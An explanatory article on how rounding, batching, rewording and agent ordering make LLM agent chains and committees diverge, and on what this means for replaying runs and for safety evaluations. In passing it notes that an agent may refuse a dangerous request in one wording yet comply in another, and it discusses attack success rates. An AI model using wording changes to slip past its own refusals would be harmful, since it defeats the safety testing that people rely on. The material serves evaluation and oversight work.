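# How small perturbations grow or fade in chains of language model agents, and what this means for safety evaluations and oversight

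## How a small difference can change what a group of agents does

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads a context (its instructions, the conversation so far, documents, tool results), then writes text or calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, and reads the result before continuing. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do research, and some connect several agents so that one works from what another wrote. Each step then depends on text from earlier steps. A change that no human reader would care about, such as a reworded sentence or a rounding difference in the model's arithmetic, can therefore lead the whole system to a different result, or its effect can disappear within a few words.

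A *perturbation* is a small change that should not affect the result, such as a rounding difference, a new random seed, a rewording, or a reordered list. Perturbations matter in safety testing because if an agent refuses a dangerous request in one wording but complies with it in another, a single test run gives a misleading picture of the agent.

### Tokens, scores and temperature

A language model writes in *tokens*, units of text that may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. To produce the next token, the model computes a score (a "logit") for every entry on the list, given everything in the context. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

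$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, which sets how randomly the program draws tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example of a customer-support agent with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate's probability is 86.9% at temperature 0.5, 63.7% at temperature 1 and 45.3% at temperature 2.

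To choose a token, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator. That interval is divided among the tokens according to their probabilities, and the program picks the token whose part contains the number. A *seed* fixes the generator's whole sequence of numbers, so a run with the same seed can produce the same result if the scores are also the same. *Greedy decoding* skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. Software usually offers it as "temperature 0", although using 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero. Some models do not allow this setting. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only the default temperature, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer quotes an error message that reports the same restriction for a GPT-5 model.

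The *margin* is the gap in score between the model's first and second choices of next token. In the customer-support example it is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15, which is wide.

### The agent loop, and how agents connect

Hydari and Iqbal break one round of an agent's work into steps. The program assembles a context from the agent's current state, and the model generates text. A parser, which is ordinary code, converts the text into an action. The tool or the outside world returns an observation, and the program adds all of this to the state for the next round. The full record of a run, including model output and tool results, is its *trajectory*. This process has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, each token joins the context for the next token, and in the outer loop, each observation joins the context for the next action.

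Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, defines a multi-agent system as one in which code coordinates several instances of a language model, each with its own context. In a *chain*, agents work in sequence, and each reads the previous agent's output. In a *committee*, agents hold rounds of discussion in a shared transcript and then decide, often by vote. The guide focuses on an orchestrator with workers, where a lead agent splits up a task, gives the parts to subagents and combines their results.

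*Topology*, meaning which agents read which others' output and in what order, limits where a difference can spread. Every later speaker in a committee can read a changed sentence in the transcript, but a changed sentence in a worker's notes reaches the orchestrator only if it carries over into the worker's summary. Handoffs also lose information, and Anthropic compares the worst cases to the game of telephone. Many systems add an *overseer*, a model that judges, monitors or approves the work of other models. A simple example is a subagent that only tests what the main agent has produced.

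### From one token to a different outcome

A perturbation that changes an outcome takes roughly this route:

1. A small difference changes the scores. A reworded prompt does so because the scores depend on the whole context. Rounding, or the mix of requests that a server happens to process together, can do so with no change in the text at all.
2. Where the margin is narrow, the new scores put a different token on top.
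3. That token enters the context, and the scores for every later token shift with it.
4. Other agents read the altered text and condition their own output on it.
5. Somewhere along the way a parser turns text into something discrete, such as a tool call or a vote.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for the change of token under greedy decoding. Let $z(v)$ be the original score of token $v$, let $\Delta z(v)$ be the change in that score, and let $v_1$ be the original winner. The winner changes if and only if some rival $v$ satisfies

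$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(v_1) > z(v_1) - z(v)$$

In words, the perturbation must lift the rival relative to the leader by more than the gap between them. A disturbance that moves all scores up together does nothing, however large it is. (The condition assumes a single top score. If two tokens tie, the software's tie-breaking rule picks one.)

Suppose a support agent is about to write a tool call, and only two tokens are likely: `lookup_order`, with a score of 2.504, and `escalate_case`, with a score of 2.500. (Real tokenizers would split these names into pieces, but the argument would be the same.) The scores differ by 0.004, so softmax at temperature 1 gives probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. One server stores the scores in FP16, a 16-bit number format with steps of about 0.002 in this range. The scores remain different, and greedy decoding picks `lookup_order`. Another server uses BF16,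 also a 16-bit format, but with steps of about 0.016 in this range, so both scores round to 2.5. The software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, typically choosing the token that comes earlier in the vocabulary. If that token is `escalate_case`, the agent escalates.

The two runs then have little in common. In the first run, the agent looks up the order, finds that the parcel arrived late and issues a refund. In the second, the agent puts the customer in a queue for human support, and the next agent in the chain drafts an apology for the wait. The later context doesn't show that the choice was 50.1 against 49.9, because the parser passed on one tool call and discarded the scores.

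When the model samples at temperature 1 with a fixed seed, the same rounding moves the boundary between the two tokens from 0.501 to 0.500. The choice flips only when the random draw falls between those two values, about once in a thousand times. Changing the seed gives a different tool call about half the time.

Real runs diverge at narrow margins, but also at wider ones. Du and colleagues ran a small model on 100 mathematics problems in both formats and got different text on 59. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied where the runs diverged. In the other 29, the margin was at least 0.001, and the researchers attributed the changes to rounding errors that had built up over earlier steps. To test the role of the margin, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, nudged the internal state of a model that generated the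 messages of all five members of a committee. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of 5,120 trials at narrow-margin tokens and in none of 2,560 trials at wide-margin tokens. Because the nudges were artificial, these rates don't show how often a deployed committee would branch. A branch can change whether an agent succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of an agent that first differ at token 94, then make different tool calls, and end with one success and one failure.

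### Why many differences vanish

Most changed tokens matter less than a changed tool name. If an agent writes "however" instead of "but", the parser extracts the same action. Du and colleagues also compared the two number formats on programming problems. With one model, only 26.2% of the answers matched token for token, but the programs had the same outcome (pass or fail) on 97.6% of the problems.

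Other agents may ignore an altered sentence. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai took fifteen cases where a small perturbation had changed the text and let the committee finish its discussion. The wording kept differing in all fifteen. An agent's stated preference or the decision changed in four, including three where the final decision changed.

A later step can also repair the damage. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine models, tampered with it partway through, and let each model continue from there. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, even after false statements or random characters, although early disturbances did more harm than late ones. The test used only problems that every model could solve, which makes recovery more likely. Even rephrasing the reasoning while keeping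 its meaning lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which tend to prompt the model to check its work. A change that looks harmless to a human reader can therefore still affect a model, so its effect has to be measured.

Finally, a vote can absorb a difference. If a committee of five is split four to one, changing a single vote doesn't change the decision, but at three to two it can. A wide margin protects the outcome of a vote in the same way that a wide gap in scores protects the choice of a token.

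### Replay, stability and correctness

People who call an agent "reliable" may mean any of three properties, none of which implies another. *Replay* means someone can repeat a run token for token. *Stability* means the result stays the same under harmless changes. *Correctness* means the result is right by some outside standard.

Replay without stability is the case that most often catches people out. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, built a committee whose exact reruns were identical, and rewordings that kept the meaning still often changed its recommendation. An engineer who only reran that committee would have seen perfect agreement every time. Replay is no sign of correctness either, since a run that refunds the wrong customer can repeat just as exactly. (That is useful for finding the bug.)

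In the programming problems above, the text differed between formats, but the outcome nearly always stayed the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures outcome consistency, which is whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails, separately from trajectory consistency, which is whether it takes a similar path each time. An auditor who needs to know which records an agent opened will care about the path even when the outcome never changes.

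An agent that answers consistently can still be wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching and reading. On 5.5 to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took at most two different paths in ten runs and its most common answer was wrong. Some of these were scoring errors, such as marking "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference answer had an ampersand, but Mehta estimates that about 70% of such cases among the hardest questions were real mistakes. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports a larger share on another set of questions. On 21 of 94, the agent mostly gave the same answer and was rarely right.

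A result can also be correct but unstable. Among 100 mathematics problems, Du and colleagues found 9 that one model solved only in BF16 and 10 that it solved only in FP16. Those 19 correct answers depended on the number format, which has nothing to do with the mathematics. An agent does not have to repeat the same steps to be correct. In Mehta's experiment, the agent took four or more different paths on some questions, and its most common answer was still right.

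### Variation, error and the need for a baseline

*Variation* is any difference between runs, whether or not they are right. *Run-to-run variation* is the part that appears when the settings are nominally identical. *Error* is wrong content. An agent that faithfully copies a false figure down a chain produces error without variation, and two good summaries can differ in wording without either being wrong.

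A majority vote over repeated runs corrects scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that most runs share. Mehta found that voting over three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, because an early wrong action tends to commit the agent to the same wrong answer each time.

Averages can completely hide changes in individual results. In the mathematics example, the model scored 27% in one format and 28% in the other, but its answers to 19 problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Safety tests often report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which an attack on an agent achieves its goal. Two runs could both have a rate of 20% even if different attacks succeeded in each.

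The remaining claim is that interaction makes small differences grow. *Amplification* means that interaction makes a difference in outcome larger, and *damping* means that interaction makes it smaller. Measuring only the committee cannot establish either, because both are comparisons with an agent working alone. Suppose that someone tries ten harmless rewordings of a case and a committee's recommendation changes under three of them. If an agent working alone also changes its recommendation under three, the discussion has neither amplified nor damped the difference. If the lone agent changes under one, the discussion has amplified the difference, and if it changes under six, the discussion has damped it. Both measurements must use the same scale, since a count of altered words before the discussion cannot be compared with a count of altered votes after it.

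In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure how far a perturbation shifts a model's behaviour when two copies of it interact, and subtract the shift that the same perturbation causes against opponents with fixed strategies. In a repeated game, the difference was positive for three model families and negative for a fourth. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai made no such comparison, so they do not claim amplification. Their three changed decisions out of fifteen show that a single token can change a committee's verdict, but the same agents might have changed their minds just as often working alone from the same altered text.

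## Making a repeated run identical

On most servers, the same prompt doesn't always give the same text at temperature 0, even though the program draws nothing at random. The model's scores shift slightly from one request to the next, and when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, the shift can change which one greedy decoding picks. People who run a model on their own machines can now prevent this by accepting slower runs, but customers of the large commercial services mostly cannot.

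### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the result can depend on the order in which it adds. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, which has no number between 1 and 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

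- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
- Large number early: 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, the two orders agree. Longer sums have more chances for rounding error. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them up 10,000 times, shuffling them each time. He got 102 different totals, all close to zero. A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each intermediate result.

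### How other users' traffic changes the order

Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, and got exactly the same numbers each time. The lab rejects the common explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that repeated runs differ because a GPU does many additions in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish. Some GPU programs do behave this way, but the ones a model needs to generate text don't.

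The size of the job can change between runs. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a *batch*, because a GPU is far more efficient that way. For each operation, the server runs a small program called a *kernel*, which divides the work among the GPU's cores. With a large batch, each core can compute one sum from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among different cores and then adds the partial sums. The two methods add the numbers in a different order, so they can round differently.

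A kernel is *batch-invariant* if a request gets the same result whatever the size of the batch, and most kernels don't meet this condition. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the size and shape of the computation affect the result, but the text of other users' requests doesn't. The server is deterministic in a strict sense, because the same full set of requests would give the same answers, but each user controls only their own request. A tester can therefore get different text from the same prompts at a busy hour and at night, with every visible setting unchanged. Servers that use other kinds of chips have the same problem.

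### How much changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model from Alibaba 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, they split into 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 that gave it as "New York City". Later differences divided these two groups into the 80 distinct texts.

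Gond and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again at six requests per second, and compared the first 512 tokens of the outputs. Hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched to the end. After the first difference, though, most outputs differed again almost immediately.

Other settings besides batch size also affect rounding. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They did this in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation across the twelve configurations for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics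 problems.

| Standard deviation across 12 configurations | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME'24 (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500 (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Answer length on AIME'24 (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Answer length on MATH500 (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points and the 9-point deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the deviation falls to about one point. Individual answers were much less stable than the overall score. In BF16, over 90% of the MATH500 problems had answers that diverged somewhere among the twelve configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Models that answer without long reasoning varied far less in answer length, by about 120 to 210 tokens on AIME'24 in BF16, but the researchers also capped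 their answers at 2,048 tokens instead of 32,768.

In one of the divergences, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, then 46.64% and 46.65% in another. At temperature 1, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap went from 0.125 to almost nothing. For scores between 16 and 32, 0.125 is exactly one step in BF16, so a single rounding could account for the change.

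Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly instead of waiting for the text to change. They put each of ten exam questions in a batch with randomly chosen other questions, ran each setting 50 times, and compared token probabilities up to the point where any run diverged. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, and the softmax formula explains the difference. With two candidate tokens, if the gap in scores changes by a small amount $\delta$, the leader's probability $p$ changes by about

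$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a 50% probability to 52.5%, but a 99% probability only to 99.1%. The effect was about the same size on four types of chip from two manufacturers, and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that a tester could estimate a model's exposure from the probabilities in a single run instead of many.

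Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches on a single GPU, while Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller batches, with each model running on two or four GPUs. Their set-ups differ too much to tell which result is more general, so a tester can't count on any particular batch size to keep variation low.

### Higher precision, fixed order, or checking afterwards

The simplest remedy is to compute in FP32. Rounding errors still occur, but they are usually too small to overcome the margin. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. They also built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits only for each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged. Neither method guarantees identical text, but both also help when the type or number of GPUs changes.

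Batch-invariant kernels add the terms of each sum in a fixed order, which guarantees that the number of requests in the batch doesn't affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite the three kinds of operation in which a model adds up many terms: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens). Attention was the hardest, because its sums grow with the text. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 because that suits the number of free cores. The new kernel always cuts in the same places, making pieces of 256 and leaving a remainder of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. A different GPU or a new software version can still change the result.

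These kernels are slower because they cannot always use the fastest method. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short texts on one GPU took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The lab had put little effort into optimising these kernels. Gond and colleagues later tested SGLang, a widely used serving program with a deterministic mode of this type, and found that the mode cut throughput by 24 to 36%, depending on the workload.

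The slowdown also affects users who never asked for identical output. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handled eleven requests at a total of 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, limits the extra work to the requests that need it:

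1. The server generates a run of tokens the fast way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. The same model recomputes those tokens in a block of fixed size. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so a fixed block gives a fixed order.
3. The server releases the tokens on which both passes agree. At the first mismatch it keeps the recomputed token, throws away everything after it and continues from there.
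4. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during the fast pass with the recomputed ones. Otherwise small differences could remain in storage and change a later token.

Checking is fast because the model can process a block of known tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new ones one by one. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. Even when every request needed deterministic output, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. At worst it recomputed 11% of the tokens. Larger blocks take less time per token to check but waste more work after a mismatch, so the system checks small blocks from several requests together. Gond and colleagues tested only an 8-billion-parameter model, and the overhead could differ for models that need many GPUs.

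For a safety test on a dedicated server, batch-invariant kernels are probably the best choice, since the slowdown affects no other users. FP32 is more useful when two laboratories want to compare results from different GPUs.

### What servers and commercial services offer in late 2026

The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both have a batch-invariant mode that is off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. The mode works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and on some AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier version of the page listed only the newer H100 and B100 families. The current page lists several dozen tested models and warns that the mode may reduce speed.

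Turning the mode on does not guarantee that it works on a given machine. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on one type of GPU with the mode turned on and passed on other hardware. A tester can check by sending one prompt several hundred times under varying load and confirming that all the answers are identical.

SGLang's deterministic mode builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels and keeps most of the usual optimisations, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It also works above temperature 0. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the seed is 42 unless the user sets another, and different seeds give different but repeatable answers. A tester can therefore collect a varied sample of runs and still replay any of them exactly.

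The most capable commercial models offer much less control. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. That also rules out Fu and colleagues' single-run estimate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises developers to omit the temperature and related settings for Claude Fable 5.2, because some values cause an error. Outside testers therefore can't request greedy decoding from either model. OpenAI's entries for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, don't mention a seed. A seed would be only a partial solution, since it usually can't remove differences that arise inside a company's servers, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

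OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for one Claude model. A tester who requests temperature 0 there gets an ordinary answer, with no error message to alert them, and may wrongly report the test as greedy.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's `chat-latest` label points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company updated it in August, October and November 2026. Models with more specific names can change too. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

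### Freezing the rest of an agent run

According to Hydari and Iqbal, the output of a single model call depends on the model's weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment. An agent's output also depends on everything that enters the context from outside. Fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database row from changing, or prevent a timeout. The checklist below builds on their account of where agent runs vary and on AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide written for training models that mostly applies here too.

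| What can change | How to hold it still | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Request a specific version, not a "latest" label | Model name, provider, any gateway, date and time |
| Decoding | Set every available option, including reasoning effort | Settings actually applied, and the seed if there is one |
| Server (if self-hosted) | Same software image, GPU type and GPU count; deterministic mode on; automatic tuning off | Number format, software versions, full configuration |
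| Context | Fix the instructions, policies and list of tools, and their order | Exact input to every model call |
| Retrieval | Search a saved copy of the documents | Query, and results in the order received |
| Memory | Start every run from the same saved state | Contents before and after the run |
| Tool results | Use recorded responses or a copy of the environment | Arguments, result and any error for each call |
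| Clock | Give the agent and its tools a fixed time | Time shown to the agent, delays, timeouts and retries |
| Parser and control code | Fix the code version | Raw model output before parsing, and the resulting action |
| Other agents | Fix the speaking order | Which agent read which text, and when |

Some of these change without the tester doing anything. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI's service for running agents has shortened long contexts by default, in the background while the agent works. Anthropic's default reasoning effort is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 but high for Claude Fable 5.2, so a test that doesn't specify the setting runs at a different effort level on each.

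Recorded tool results cover only the calls that the original run made. If the first run looked up order 4417 and the rerun looks up the customer instead, the recording has no result to return. The replay program should then stop and report where the runs diverged, since an invented or empty result would create a third trajectory. A working copy of the database would let the rerun continue, but it takes more effort to build.

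When a commercial model can't repeat its own output, an engineer can still run its recorded responses through the parser and the control code. This tests everything except the model, and often shows why a strange tool call went through. Continuing an old conversation with the live model is harder. Anthropic ties Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning to the account that produced it. If an unlinked account sends the stored conversation, the service removes that reasoning, but the request still succeeds. An outside auditor could therefore appear to replay a run without giving the model its earlier reasoning.

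A perfect replay repeats only one trajectory and gives no information about nearby ones. With the batch-invariant kernels on, a tester would have seen 1,000 identical texts about Feynman and could not have learned from them that a rounding difference was enough to change how the text described his birthplace. To find out whether a refusal or a decision is stable, a tester has to change the input on purpose, as Shimao and colleagues did with their committee.

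## Choosing harmless changes to test: wording, format and the order of agents

Before testing whether an agent's decision is stable, a tester has to choose changes that ought to leave the decision alone. Which changes qualify depends on the task. Swapping two lines is harmless in a list of ingredients, but not in the steps of a recipe. Most tests draw on five families:

- Rewording keeps the content and changes the words. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".
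- Formatting covers separators, capital letters, spacing and numbering. For an agent it also covers what tools return, such as the order of the fields in a database's reply or the way it writes dates.
- With reordered options, the tester shuffles the answers that the model chooses from, and records the chosen answer instead of its letter.
- With reordered speakers, the agents keep their instructions but take their turns in a different order.
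- New seeds leave the text as it is. Where a service accepts no seed, plain repeats serve the same purpose.

Formatting changes are the easiest kind to generate automatically. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that splits a template such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" into labels, separators, gaps for the text, and the string that joins the fields. A program then replaces each part with another from a fixed list, so "(A)" may become "[A]". It can change a label's capitalization but not its words, so every format it produces means the same as the original.

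### Checking that the meaning survives

Rewordings need checking because a language model usually writes them. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They checked the four riskiest kinds of edit (typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words) on six sets of questions. For each combination of edit and question set, three experts labelled 35 samples and a judge model labelled 100. The judge's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, and it marked 5 of 2,400 samples as failures. The failures were systematic. For example, splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous.

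*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a similar check with two judge models from different companies, neither of which saw the other's verdict. The researchers also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves.

Safety tests often have no correct answer to compare against. A tester can instead list everything a fair decision could depend on, such as what the user wants, the stated purpose and the user's permissions, and reject any variant that changes an item on the list. Testers who judge variants only by general similarity will miss some of these changes. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, intended one of their prompts as a minor rewording of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, but it added an instruction to give ideas that "go beyond typical uses".

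Removing a sentence that looks irrelevant can also change a model's behavior. *MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool's result conflicts with what they remember. One prompt included a sentence stating that the model could not call the tool again, which has no bearing on whether the tool is right. Removing that sentence made the model follow correct tool results 9.3 percentage points less often.

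The size of an edit also affects how often a model's answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model whether patients could manage their condition at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Two families of edits are therefore comparable only if they change similar amounts of text.

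Harmless changes are especially important as a control when a tester wants to show that a model reacts to something in particular. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure doesn't show gender bias on its own. Repeating the unchanged prompt is not a sufficient control, because it only measures sampling noise. In another of their tests, 14 of 24 effects were larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase of matching size. The method can still find real bias, since it detected gender bias when models guessed people's professions from their biographies.

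### From fragile prompts to better scoring

Formatting seemed to matter a great deal in a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, who tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models and models with instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) were still sensitive to format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so changing the format could change which of two models scored higher.

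In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Traditional scoring looks for an exact string or compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in its own words. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model decided whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results without a judge model.

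Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six sets, under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. At least one template changed the result on the other 27%, and this share rose to 48% among the hardest science questions. The researchers take these figures as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for ranking models by their average scores, but 27% is high for a safety tester who cares about individual cases.

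*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of 140,000 answers from four models, also traces much of the difference in accuracy between formats to whether a program could parse the answer. In an exam, that is a fault in the marking, but an agent's parser is part of the system, so a tool call it can't read is never run. Testers should therefore count unreadable outputs separately instead of correcting them by hand.

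Newer models still react to some changes. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025 alongside open ones. For each family of changes, the table gives the drop in accuracy under the most damaging change, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Typos, spacing and similar | Padding with extra characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
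|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they take the worst result in each family and the researchers ran each variant only once. The typos were also frequent, since by default each word had a 50% chance of containing one. The results may understate the effect of paraphrasing, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering only slightly reduced its average drop under the most damaging word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

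The table also shows why a tester should report each family of changes separately. Llama 3.1 8B would look very stable in a test made up of paraphrases and very unstable in one made up of padding, so a pooled figure would mostly depend on the proportion of each in the test. The remedies also differ by family. A better parser can fix some format problems, while repeated runs and a vote can reduce the effect of seeds.

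Stability under one kind of change does not guarantee stability under another. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from a table in response to two similar prompts. Each prompt could give a very stable list on repeated runs, but for some models the two lists barely overlapped. (The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of that difference may be legitimate.)

The few tests with models from 2026 have mixed results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports that models' choices in 262 dilemmas were robust to the rewrites tested, with four runs of each. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten questions from international surveys of values. They measured variation over ten seeds and over 30 wordings separately, then added the two standard deviations. In 49 of 117 cases,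 a model's total was larger than the spread between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no variation between seeds, but only because the researchers ran it with deterministic settings.

### How much comes from the prompt, the model and chance

To separate the effect of a prompt from chance, a tester has to run each prompt many times. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models 10 prompts about uses for a plastic bottle and collected 100 answers for each combination, or 12,000 in all. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and a program counted them (the count is called "fluency"). The researchers then modelled each score as a sum:

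$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of model $m$, and $\beta_p$ is the effect of prompt $p$. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ accounts for prompts that suit some models better than others, and $\varepsilon_{mpr}$ is the remaining variation between repeated runs $r$. The variance of each term gives its share of the total variance.

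| Share of variance | Prompt | Model | Model and prompt together | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 36.4% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Fluency | 4.2% | 51.3% | 10.8% | 33.7% |

The 36% covers more than harmless rewording, because five of the ten prompts were deliberate strategies. One of these told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, which raised average originality from 3.49 to 3.89. A prompt full of typos scored 3.48, and one that banned titles and colons scored 3.51. Based on the published averages, the variance among the original prompt and its four minor variants is about a seventh of the variance among all ten prompts.

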